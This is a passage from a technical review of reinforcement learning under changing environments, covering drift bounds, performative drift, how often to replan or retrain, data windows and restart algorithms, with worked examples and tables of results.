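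Theorem 1 of Pettet and colleagues bounds the change in the optimal action values by γηR/(1−γ)², where η is the L1 distance and R is the largest reward. With their discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the bound is 13,200, although no policy can score more than 1. They call the bound "admittedly loose". Most of the excess comes from allowing a reward of 1 at every step, when a run can receive it only once. Using the span of the value function, which is then at most 1, lowers the bound for a fixed policy to 66, which is still vacuous.

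The overlap argument gives a tighter bound. If the original route takes n moves, the policy still completes it without a slip with probability (1−δ_P)ⁿ, so it loses at most 1 − (1−δ_P)ⁿ of its success rate. The table gives this bound for an illustrative four-move route. The bound would be higher for a longer route.

| Probability of the intended move | TV distance | Theorem 1 | Overlap bound, four moves | Measured loss |
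|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.833 | 0.167 | 3,300 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| 0.633 | 0.367 | 7,260 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| 0.433 | 0.567 | 11,220 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 0.333 | 0.667 | 13,200 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

The measured losses are smaller than the bound because a slip often leaves the agent on solid ice, and the policy directs it to the goal from there. As the ice becomes more slippery, more of the slips end in a hole and the loss approaches the bound.

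Pettet and colleagues use Theorem 1 to justify a planner that blends the old policy's action values with a fresh search in an up-to-date model. On the most slippery ice, this planner reached the goal 94% of the time, compared with 12% for the old policy, so most of the loss was avoidable. Adapting didn't help under the mildest change, where both succeeded 83% of the time.

However, one of the guarantees they derive for the planner is wrong. They show correctly that the blend picks the best action if its error is at most half the gap between the best and second-best actions in the new environment. That gap is unknown, so they replace it with an *upper* limit (the old gap plus twice the bound from Theorem 1), but the argument needs a lower limit. With all the weight on the old values, the resulting condition always holds, which would mean that an outdated policy never picks a wrong action.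 Subtracting twice the bound instead of adding it fixes the argument, but the bound on Frozen Lake is in the thousands, so the condition can never be met there.

TV distance is even less informative in Cart Pole, where a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright and scores a point per step, up to 2,500. The physics is deterministic, so almost any change in gravity leads to a slightly different next state and gives a TV distance of 1. Raising gravity from 9.8 to 20 m/s² did not lower the old policy's score, but raising it to 50 m/s² reduced the score to 22. The loss also does not always grow with the size of the change. When the researchers raised the mass from its original 0.1 kg, the policy scored 500 at 1.0 kg, 1,250 at 1.2 kg and 475 at 1.3 kg.

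Researchers had been building such tests separately, each changing the environment in their own way. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a common toolkit that adds drift to widely used simulated tasks. The user chooses which parameter changes, when and how, and whether the agent is told about it. One of the toolkit's measures, "ensemble regret", is close to the subject of this report despite its name, because it runs a set of trained policies in the old and new environments and averages the change in their total reward. Another measure is the largest change in any single transition probability. It equals the TV distance for the Frozen Lake change, where only one outcome loses probability, but it can be far smaller in other cases. If fifty outcomes each lose 0.01 and fifty others each gain 0.01, the largest single change is 0.01 and the TV distance is 0.5.

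Keplinger and colleagues compared six methods after the environment changed, including a policy trained beforehand by double deep Q-learning (DDQN) and not updated. The scores below are for agents that were not told of the change. AlphaZero here combines a trained network with search. RATS is Lecarpentier and Rachelson's risk-averse planner, and Bridge is a version of the grid on which they first tested it.

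| Task and probability of the intended move | Unadapted DDQN policy | AlphaZero | RATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| Frozen Lake, 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Frozen Lake, 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Bridge, 0.8 | −0.72 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Bridge, 0.6 | −0.78 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Bridge, 0.4 | −0.82 | −0.26 | −0.98 |

The unadapted policy beat AlphaZero at every level on Frozen Lake but did far worse than AlphaZero on Bridge. So the same nominal change can leave an old policy competitive in one task and far behind in another. The comparison ranks the methods but doesn't show how much value each one lost, because it includes no scores from before the change.

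The web agents in SkillShift-Bench are closer to deployed systems. They reuse skills they learned before a website changed. Chen and colleagues tested them on sites running GitLab (a tool for software teams), Magento (for online shops) and WordPress (for publishing). The changes were a new version or theme, altered page code and layout, and pop-up windows that blocked clicks. The table gives success rates for four methods of learning skills.

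| Method | Original site | New version | New version with pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 50.1% | 41.3% | 16.9% |
| ASI | 53.7% | 41.8% | 15.8% |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1% | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| WALT | 46.8% | 41.2% | 19.1% |

Across the original and new versions combined, pop-ups cut the average success rate from 41.0% to 18.7%, while altered page code cut it only to 35.2%. A pop-up that always intercepts a click gives a TV distance of 1 at that step, so a bound based on TV does not rule out complete failure. The agents still succeeded nearly half as often as before because they could often close the window and continue. All three language models the agents used date from 2025, so newer agents may recover more often.

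Chen and colleagues also tested a partial remedy that doesn't change the learned skills. Before each step, the method checks which candidate actions are possible on the current page and ranks them accordingly. In a separate comparison using ASI's skills, this raised the average success rate from 37.9% to 41.3%. On the new version with pop-ups, the success rate rose by only 2.2 percentage points, from 17.8% to 20.0%, compared with a total loss of 35 points since the original site.

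### Drift that the policy causes

The policy itself can also change the environment. Li and colleagues note that people who receive prompts for a long time may stop responding to them. This could happen sooner under a policy that sends a prompt every week than in the trial, which sent them in about one week in four.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a robot that does one job a day, either walking or running. Walking earns 8 and running earns 10, but each day of running wears the motors and slightly reduces all later earnings. If the reduction is 1%, running always earns more than walking would on the same day, however worn the motors are. Yet a robot that runs every day earns less than 8 a day after about three weeks, and from day 48 its total is below that of a robot that always walked.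 A forecasting method that attributes the wear to outside causes would recommend running every day.

The error arises when an analyst uses one policy's history to forecast another's value. If the robot mostly ran in the past, importance sampling correctly shows that walking would have earned less each day than the day before. An analyst who extends that trend will predict that walking will keep getting worse, but the decline would stop if the robot walked. A policy deployed unchanged throughout does not have this problem, because its record already includes the wear it causes.

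The 2023 method, OPEN, corrects for this in two stages. It first estimates what the policy of interest would have earned in each past episode. It then reweights the record so that the change from one episode to the next reflects what would happen if that policy were running, and fits a rule that predicts the next value from the current one. Ordinary regression would give a biased rule because the past values are noisy estimates, so OPEN removes the bias with instrumental variables, a technique from economics. The main assumption is that a policy's current value is enough to predict how that value will change under a given choice of policy. This can fail when there is hidden wear. Two robots may earn the same reward today even though one has a motor about to fail, and only a longer history might distinguish them.

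*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) models such feedback in a general form by making the transitions and rewards functions of the deployed policy. It distinguishes a policy's value in an environment that another policy has shaped from its *performative* value, which is its value in the environment it shapes itself. A simulator built from old records gives the first value, not the performative value that the operator receives.

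Their example has one state and two actions, a and b. A policy that chooses a with probability θ receives a reward of 1/2 − εθ for a and 1/2 + εθ for b. Let ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, and suppose the current policy has θ = 1/4. The rewards are then 0.45 for a and 0.55 for b, and the policy's value is 52.5. An analyst who treats these rewards as fixed would predict a value of 55 for always choosing b. But switching to that policy makes θ zero, which lowers the reward for b to 0.5 and gives the new policy a value of 50. The reward mismatch between the two environments is 0.05, for which the basic bound is 5, equal to the difference between the predicted and actual values.

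So the bounds hold under policy-caused drift only if δ_P and δ_r cover the changes that the policy causes. Suppose a new machine cannot fail, and a year at the slow setting raises its failure probability by 0.001. The overlap bound then limits the loss to 9.0. If a year at normal speed causes five times as much wear, the mismatch is 0.005 and the machine can lose 33.1. If an operator measured drift at the slow setting and then switched to normal speed, the loss could far exceed the guaranteed limit.

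The environment may also respond gradually to a deployed policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) studies this case. The environment keeps drifting after deployment, even under a fixed policy and with no outside cause, so a short trial measures only the beginning of the change. If the response were immediate, the environment would change once at deployment and then stay the same until the policy changed.

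Retraining on fresh data does not necessarily solve the problem, because each new policy changes the environment again. Mandal and colleagues call a policy *stable* if it is optimal in the environment it produces. In their example, always choosing b is stable because both actions then give a reward of 0.5, but it has a lower value than the policy with θ = 1/4. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore aims for the policy with the highest performative value.

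Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and training includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. In their one-state example with the numbers above, the required penalty coefficient is about 4.8 million, while the total reward cannot exceed 100. With a penalty that large, the rewards would have almost no effect on training, and the policy would choose the two actions about equally often.

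## Deciding when to replan or retrain

A fall in a policy's value justifies replacing the policy only if another would now do better. An operator can look for a better policy by replanning (computing one from an updated model) or retraining (learning one from new data). Both take money or time, or reduce output, so whether to do either depends on how much value a new policy could recover.

### Recoverable loss

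The *recoverable loss* is the highest value any policy can reach in the current environment, minus the old policy's value there. Suppose the machine with two speeds earns 1 per step at normal speed and 0.9 at the slow setting, and fails with probability 0.005 per step at either speed. With γ = 0.99, the best policy is to run at normal speed, which has a value of 66.89. The table shows how that policy performs after three changes.

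| Change | Old policy's value | Best value | Fall in value | Recoverable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output drops by 10% at both speeds | 60.20 | 60.20 | 6.69 | 0 |
| Failure risk at the slow setting drops to 0.002 | 66.89 | 75.13 | 0 | 8.24 |
| Failure risk at normal speed rises to 0.01 | 50.25 | 60.20 | 16.64 | 9.95 |

When all rewards fall by the same amount or proportion, the ranking of the policies stays the same, so retraining would gain nothing. An operator who watches only the current policy's returns will not notice when a better option appears, because the policy earns as much as before even though it is no longer the best.

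The rise in failure risk at normal speed has both effects. Normal speed remains the better choice until its value has fallen by a tenth, to 60.20, the value of the slow setting. A new policy cannot recover that loss, but it can recover the further fall from 60.20 to 50.25 by switching to the slow setting.

To bound the recoverable loss, let V^π be the old policy's value and V* the optimal value before the change, and let hats mark the same values afterwards. Adding and subtracting the old values gives

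V̂* − V̂^π = (V* − V^π) + (V̂* − V*) + (V^π − V̂^π).

The recoverable loss is therefore at most the old policy's original suboptimality plus the sizes of two shifts, one in the optimal value and one in the policy's own value. The basic bound and the overlap bound each limit both shifts, so, as in Mastin and Jaillet's result, a policy that was optimal before the change has a recoverable loss of at most twice either bound. When the failure risk rises, the optimal value falls by 6.69 and the policy's own value by 16.64, so the recoverable loss is 0 − 6.69 + 16.64 = 9.95. Adding the sizes of the shifts gives 23.33, because it ignores that the two falls partly cancel. Twice the overlap bound, for a mismatch of 0.005, is 66.2.

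Maity, Modak and Toso (2026), in *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes*, prove a version that counts only the changes encountered by the deployed policy and the new optimal policy. Their lemma compares a fitted model with the real environment and requires the deployed policy to be optimal in the model. The old environment can therefore take the model's place if the deployed policy was optimal there. In the units used here, their bound is the sum of the visit-weighted bounds for the two policies. An operator can count the deployed policy's visits, but can't count the new optimal policy's visits until that policy is found.

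### How often to update

Suppose the recoverable loss per step is c times the policy's age in steps, and each update costs C, measured in units of reward. An operator who updates every n steps then pays, on average,

C/n + cn/2 per step.

Longer intervals spread the cost of updating over more steps but leave an older policy in charge. The total is smallest when the two parts are equal, which happens at

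n = √(2C/c),

where the average cost is √(2cC) per step. If c = 0.00005 and C = 100, the best interval is 2,000 steps. The loss rises to 0.1 per step just before each update, and the average cost, including updates, is also 0.1 per step.

The exact interval matters little. Updating every 1,000 or every 4,000 steps gives a loss of 0.125 per step, 25% above the minimum. Since the best interval is proportional to the square root of c, misjudging c by a factor of four changes the interval by a factor of two and raises the loss by at most 25%.

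The formula assumes that:

- the recoverable loss grows linearly and at a constant rate;
- every update costs the same, takes effect at once and returns the loss to zero;
- the run is much longer than one interval;
- a bad step under the old policy does no lasting damage that later steps inherit.

Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. If each new policy starts with a fixed loss, for example because its training data were limited, the best interval does not change. If nothing is recoverable for the first a₀ steps, perhaps because normal speed is still the better choice, the best interval becomes √(2C/c + a₀²). With a₀ = 1,000, it rises from 2,000 to 2,236 steps. The assumption about lasting damage is harder to relax, because a machine that has failed permanently gains nothing from a new policy.

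The rate c must include only the loss that retraining can recover. If output drops steadily and equally at both speeds, the policy's value keeps falling but c is zero, and the operator should never retrain. Using the fall in value as c would lead to regular retraining with no benefit.

In environments that recover from failures, the average-reward bound gives a cautious value for c. If the old policy chose the best action in every state, its average reward can fall by at most δ_r + δ_P·span(h), where h is the policy's bias, and the best average reward can rise by at most as much. With a slow transition drift of Δ_P per step and constant rewards, c is at most 2Δ_P·span(h). A span of 5 and a drift of 0.000005 per step give 0.00005, the figure used above. But if the true rate is a hundredth of this limit, an operator who relies on the limit updates ten times too often, at about five times the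 minimum cost.

A similar trade-off governs how much randomness a learning agent should add to its actions. Randomness helps the agent find a new optimum after a change, but it lowers reward while the environment is stable. Wang and colleagues show that the agent's loss per round is at most C₁ξ/λ + C₂λ, where λ is the weight on randomness and ξ measures how far the best solution has just moved. The weight that minimizes this bound is √(C₁ξ/C₂). It doubles when ξ quadruples, just as the best update frequency doubles when c quadruples.

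### Spending a limited number of updates

A robot may have only enough battery for a few updates, and its environment may change in bursts. *When Should a Robot Replan?* (Musavi, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026) studies when such a robot should update. The environment is a time-varying MDP with transitions P_t and rewards r_t over T steps. The robot can update B times. It knows the rewards and a limit ε_t on how much any single transition probability can change from step t to the next, but it doesn't know the transitions themselves.

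At each update, the robot observes its latest transition and re-estimates the transition probabilities, choosing the values that make its recorded transitions most likely without exceeding the drift limits. It then plans a fixed number of steps ahead and keeps the first step of the plan, which assigns an action to every state. The robot reuses this policy until the next update. During that time it does not observe its state but assumes it is following the single most likely path under the old model, so it may apply the policy to the wrong state.

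Musavi and colleagues measure performance by dynamic regret, which they define as the expected reward of an optimal policy that knows all the transitions and always sees the state, minus the robot's expected reward. Their Theorem 1 bounds this regret by a sum over the steps of the run. Every step includes an error from the latest update, which comes from the estimated model and the limited planning horizon. Each step t without an update adds four more terms. In the table, τ is the time of the latest update.

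| Term | Size | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate drift | 2Dε̄ + δ̄ | The environment at step t differs from the one at step τ |
| Accumulated drift | Sum over future steps j of 2α^ℓ(Dε̃_j + δ̃_j) | The future seen from step t differs from the future seen from step τ |
| Residual horizon | α^k·D, where k is (T−t−1)/m rounded down | Fewer steps remain at step t than at step τ |
| State mismatch | Largest reward span + D × largest TV distance between two actions | The robot acts on a guessed state |

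In the immediate term, ε̄ is the largest TV distance between P_t and P_τ over all states and actions. The reward part, δ̄, is the largest span of reward changes over all states, where a state's span is the largest change across actions minus the smallest. The accumulated term compares steps that lie equally far ahead of τ and t. Its ε̃_j is the largest TV distance between P_j and P_(j+t−τ), and its δ̃_j is the largest absolute difference between the corresponding rewards. The exponent ℓ rises by one after every m steps. In the state-mismatch term, the reward span and the TV distance compare different actions in the same state at step t.

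The diameter D is defined as before, except that it counts only trips to the state with the highest optimal value. The constants m and α come from a mixing assumption about two runs, one following the optimal policy and the other the robot's. From any two starting states, the runs' state distributions after m steps must overlap by at least 1−α. Differences shrink by a factor of α every m steps, so α plays the role that β had earlier.

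Under steady drift, these terms lead back to the simple schedule. If transitions drift by at most Δ_P per step and rewards by at most Δ_r, the immediate and accumulated terms together are at most c times the policy's age, with

c = 2(DΔ_P + Δ_r)(1 + m/(1−α)).

The repairable machine with failure and repair probabilities of 0.1 has D = 10, m = 1 and α = 0.8. With constant rewards, c is 120Δ_P, while the average-reward argument gives 10Δ_P.

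The theorem only partly separates recoverable from unrecoverable losses. If all rewards fall equally, the old policy is still optimal, so the loss is unrecoverable. Such a fall adds nothing to the immediate term, because δ̄ is a span, but it does add to the accumulated term, which uses absolute differences.

The mixing assumption and the diameter D come from Zhang, Nakahira and Qu (2024), in *Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information*. Their algorithm replans at every step using forecasts of the next k steps. If the forecasts are exact, its regret is at most T·D times a factor that shrinks exponentially with k. With a diameter of 10 and a factor of 0.8^k, forecasting 31 steps ahead keeps the average regret below 0.01 per step. They also show that in some environments without mixing, every algorithm has regret proportional to T.

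Zhang, Nakahira and Qu require overlap for every pair of policies. Musavi and colleagues state the condition for only one pair, although their proof relies on the same contraction result. They also assume without proof that values in the estimated model have a span of at most D. In any case, the theorem gives no guarantee for a machine that can fail permanently, because a failed machine never works again, which makes D infinite.

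### From the theorem to an update rule

The update rule computes a score at each step from three of the theorem's four terms:

S = w₁·log(1+R) + w₂·log(1+I) + w₃·log(1+A),

where R, I and A stand for the residual-horizon, immediate and accumulated terms. The robot starts an update when S reaches a threshold. It also starts one when the time since the last update reaches the number of remaining steps divided by the number of remaining updates. This second condition ensures that the robot uses all B updates.

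The score uses substitutes for the drift terms. The term I is the sum of the limits ε since the last update. These limits apply to the largest change in any single probability, not to the TV distance. The term A is I multiplied by a factor that depends on m, α and the time left. The theorem's accumulated term depends on future transitions, but its substitute uses only past drift. Musavi and colleagues set each weight to 0 or 1 and use trial runs to choose the active terms, the threshold and the values of D, α and m. The score omits the state-mismatch term. The theorem bounds the regret of any schedule, so it does not show that this rule is better than another.

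The main experiments simulate a Mars rover that has to cross a grid to the opposite corner. The rover sometimes slips, making a random move instead of the commanded one. The slip probability changes over time but never exceeds 0.6. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 20.

The theorem's bound is vacuous here. On a 12-by-12 grid, the far corner is 22 moves from the goal, so D is at least 22. Two different moves from the same cell can lead to distributions that differ by at least 0.4 in total variation distance. The state-mismatch term therefore adds at least 8.8 at every step between updates. In a 50-step run with four updates, these terms add up to almost 400, but no policy can lose more than 55.

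The simulations give the robot the true transition probabilities at each update and the exact drift limits, so they test only the timing of updates. The table shows the average regret over 1,000 runs for five of the eight settings. "Even spacing" places the first update at step 1 and the last at the final step. "Tuned spacing" uses trial runs to choose the best starting offset. "Drift threshold" updates when enough drift has built up.

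| Drift pattern | Steps | Updates | Adaptive rule | Even spacing | Tuned spacing | Drift threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bursts, the second late and fast | 80 | 2 | 1.91 | 4.93 | 2.78 | 3.87 |
| One narrow late burst | 70 | 2 | 0.83 | 2.24 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Two equal bursts | 50 | 4 | 0.60 | 1.09 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Regular waves | 50 | 3 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Three short bursts | 60 | 6 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

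The adaptive rule has the lowest regret in all eight settings, but some of its margin comes from weak baselines. Even spacing wastes its last update on the final step, which is why it does so badly with only two updates. Even spacing was one of the options for tuned spacing in every setting, yet with three short bursts the tuned schedule had almost 50% more regret than even spacing. The tuning runs evidently did not always identify the best schedule.

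The 80-step result raises the same doubt. There are only two updates, and the first is fixed at step 1, so tuning the spacing can put the second at any step. The adaptive rule also amounts to choosing one fixed step for the second update, because its timing depends only on the known drift pattern. Tuned spacing should therefore match the adaptive rule, but the reported regrets are 2.78 for tuned spacing and 1.91 for the adaptive rule.

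The rule needs some tuning, but not separately for each environment. With one configuration for all eight settings, its regret averaged 73% of the regret under tuned spacing, compared with 68% when Musavi and colleagues tuned the rule for each setting. Overstating the drift limits by 50% raised the figure to 80%.

On four 20-step problems, they also compared the single configuration with the best of all possible schedules. Under linear drift, the single configuration's regret was 0.037, against 0.034 for tuned spacing and 0.027 for the best schedule. It did slightly worse than tuned spacing on a late burst and slightly better on the other two problems. The differences from tuned spacing are all smaller than the uncertainty in the averages, but under linear drift the difference from the best schedule is about ten times the uncertainty in that difference.

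Excluding the first update, the rule made 46% of its updates during periods of rapid drift, compared with 64% for the drift threshold, yet it had lower regret. Its advantage therefore does not come from updating whenever the environment changes fastest. An update made during a burst of drift can be out of date by the time the burst ends.

Musavi and colleagues also flew a small Crazyflie quadrotor through 15 layouts at each of three obstacle densities, with simulated wind and six updates in 60 steps. Among dense obstacles, the adaptive rule reached the goal in 73% of layouts, compared with 67% for the drift threshold and 60% for tuned spacing. The difference between the adaptive rule and the drift threshold is only one layout out of 15. The adaptive rule averaged 0.47 collisions per layout, compared with 0.60 for the drift threshold and 0.73 for tuned spacing. Without obstacles, tuned spacing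 reached the goal in every layout and the adaptive rule in 93%.

### How much old data to keep

A new policy also depends on the data used to train it. Older records reduce random error, but they describe an environment that no longer exists. Suppose an operator estimates a probability from the last w observations, each with standard deviation σ, while the true probability drifts by Δ between observations. The random error is about σ/√w. The average record is w/2 observations old, so drift adds a bias of about Δw/2. The sum is smallest when

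w = (σ/Δ)^(2/3).

For a failure probability near 0.01, σ is about 0.1. If the probability drifts by 0.0000001 per step, the best window is the last 10,000 working steps, which gives a random error of about 0.001 and a bias of about 0.0005. If the drift is eight times faster, the best window is a quarter as long and the total error doubles.

If the total drift over T steps is B, then Δ is B/T, and the smallest error per step grows as (B/T)^(1/3). The total error over T steps is therefore proportional to B^(1/3)·T^(2/3), a common rate in the theory. RestartQ-UCB, a learning algorithm that erases everything it has learned at regular intervals, has a regret guarantee that grows at this rate. According to Nonaka and colleagues, the prescribed interval is proportional to (T/B)^(2/3), the same power as in the window formula. With five states, five actions, five steps per episode and a combined L1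 variation budget of 10 over 50,000 steps, the algorithm restarts every 2,500 steps.

Iten, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics*, extend this trade-off to robots with continuous positions and speeds. They bound the error of the learned model by its statistical uncertainty plus a multiple of all the drift within the retained data. The statistical uncertainty doesn't reveal the drift, so a model trained on years of outdated records can appear very accurate. Apart from factors for the complexity of the dynamics, the regret over K episodes grows as

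K/√p + p^(3/2)·P,

where p is the number of episodes kept and P is the variation budget for the dynamics. Choosing p proportional to √K gives a regret of order (1+P)·K^(3/4). If the learner keeps everything, p equals K and any fixed amount of drift makes the bound useless for large K. This bound is only an upper limit and does not prove that forgetting is necessary, but the experiments suggest that it helps.

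In one experiment, a remote-controlled car learned to park by sliding into position, and its maximum throttle began to fall at episode 14. By episode 30, the version that periodically emptied its data buffer could still park, while the version that kept all its data could not. The researchers also tested simulated robots with weakening motors, where limiting the data again reduced regret. In those tests, they also moved the neural networks' parameters 20% of the way towards random values from time to time, so the improvement may not come from the data limits alone.

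Using a single window of past data for the whole environment discards useful records when only part of the environment changes. Maity and colleagues' method chooses a separate history for each reward and each set of next-state probabilities. It starts with the current deployment and adds older ones as long as a single value lies within the confidence intervals of all the histories tried so far. If at most a fraction ε of the model's entries changes between deployments, the method needs data from only about 1/ε past deployments. For small ε, its long-run average loss grows as √(ε/H), where H is the number of observations per deployment.

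In simulations with 50 states and four actions, using separate histories instead of a common one reduced the average loss over the last 40 deployments by 28% when ε was 0.02 and by 65% when it was 0.005. The guarantee requires samples of every action in every state. A fixed policy that always runs a machine at normal speed produces no data on the slow setting, so its records cannot show that the slow setting has improved.

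### When to restart

Scheduled restarts erase useful knowledge when the environment has not changed. Nonaka and colleagues propose an *adaptive* restart, which compares projected rewards. Let r_C be the reward over a recent window, r_B the best reward over any past window, r_L the reward over the first window, when the agent was still learning, and n the number of windows left. The agent restarts if

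r_C·n < r_L + r_B·(n−1),

which is the same as (r_B − r_C)·n > r_B − r_L. The apparent recoverable loss over the remaining time must exceed the cost of learning again. If the best window earned 100, the current one 80 and the learning window 40, a restart pays off only if more than three windows remain.

This test assumes that the best past reward is still attainable. If all rewards fall equally, r_C falls too and can trigger a restart that recovers none of the lost reward. The test also misses the appearance of a better option, because that leaves r_C unchanged, and Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

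They also propose *partial* restarts, which retain some of what the agent has learned. RestartQ-UCB resets every action value to its theoretical maximum to encourage exploration, while a partial restart raises each value by only the largest change that the variation budgets allow. Together, adaptive and partial restarts reduced dynamic regret relative to RestartQ-UCB by 74% in randomly generated environments and by 45% in a task with rare rewards and abrupt changes. A third variant, which changes only selected action values, reduced regret by 91% on that task, but it was built on a different learning algorithm. Each figure comes from five trials in small environments, and the partial restarts relied on knowing the variation budgets.

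Wei and Luo's MASTER (2021) needs no such knowledge. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) describes MASTER as checking whether the learner's results still satisfy a guarantee that would hold in an unchanging environment, and restarting if they do not. This gives a near-optimal rate in theory, but in practice the check can need an unrealistic number of episodes to detect a change.

DARLING tests directly for changes in the environment. At regular intervals it runs a probing episode, trying random actions in selected states and checking whether the average rewards or next states have shifted. The learner does not train on these episodes. Probing sacrifices some reward, but it can reveal that an action the current policy never takes has improved.

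The table compares how dynamic regret grows over K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. It omits constants and logarithmic factors. For Iten and colleagues, it also omits the episode length and the complexity of the dynamics.

| Method | Measure of change | Growth of dynamic regret | Must know the amount of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RestartQ-UCB | Variation budget B | (SAB)^(1/3)·H^(5/3)·K^(2/3) | Yes |
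| Iten and colleagues | Variation budget P | (1+P)·K^(3/4) | No |
| MASTER | M abrupt changes | √(SAH⁵MK) | No |
| DARLING | M abrupt changes | √(SAH³MK) | No |

Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on DARLING's worst-case rate by more than logarithmic factors. DARLING's guarantee holds only if the changes are far enough apart and the probed states are reachable.

With any of these methods, the average loss per episode is guaranteed to shrink towards zero only if changes become rarer over time. If the environment changes abruptly once every 1,000 episodes indefinitely, M is K/1,000 and DARLING's regret bound grows in proportion to K. With five states, five actions and five steps per episode, and ignoring the omitted factors, this bound allows a loss of about 1.8 per episode out of a maximum of 5. MASTER's bound allows 8.8, which is above the maximum and so guarantees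 nothing.
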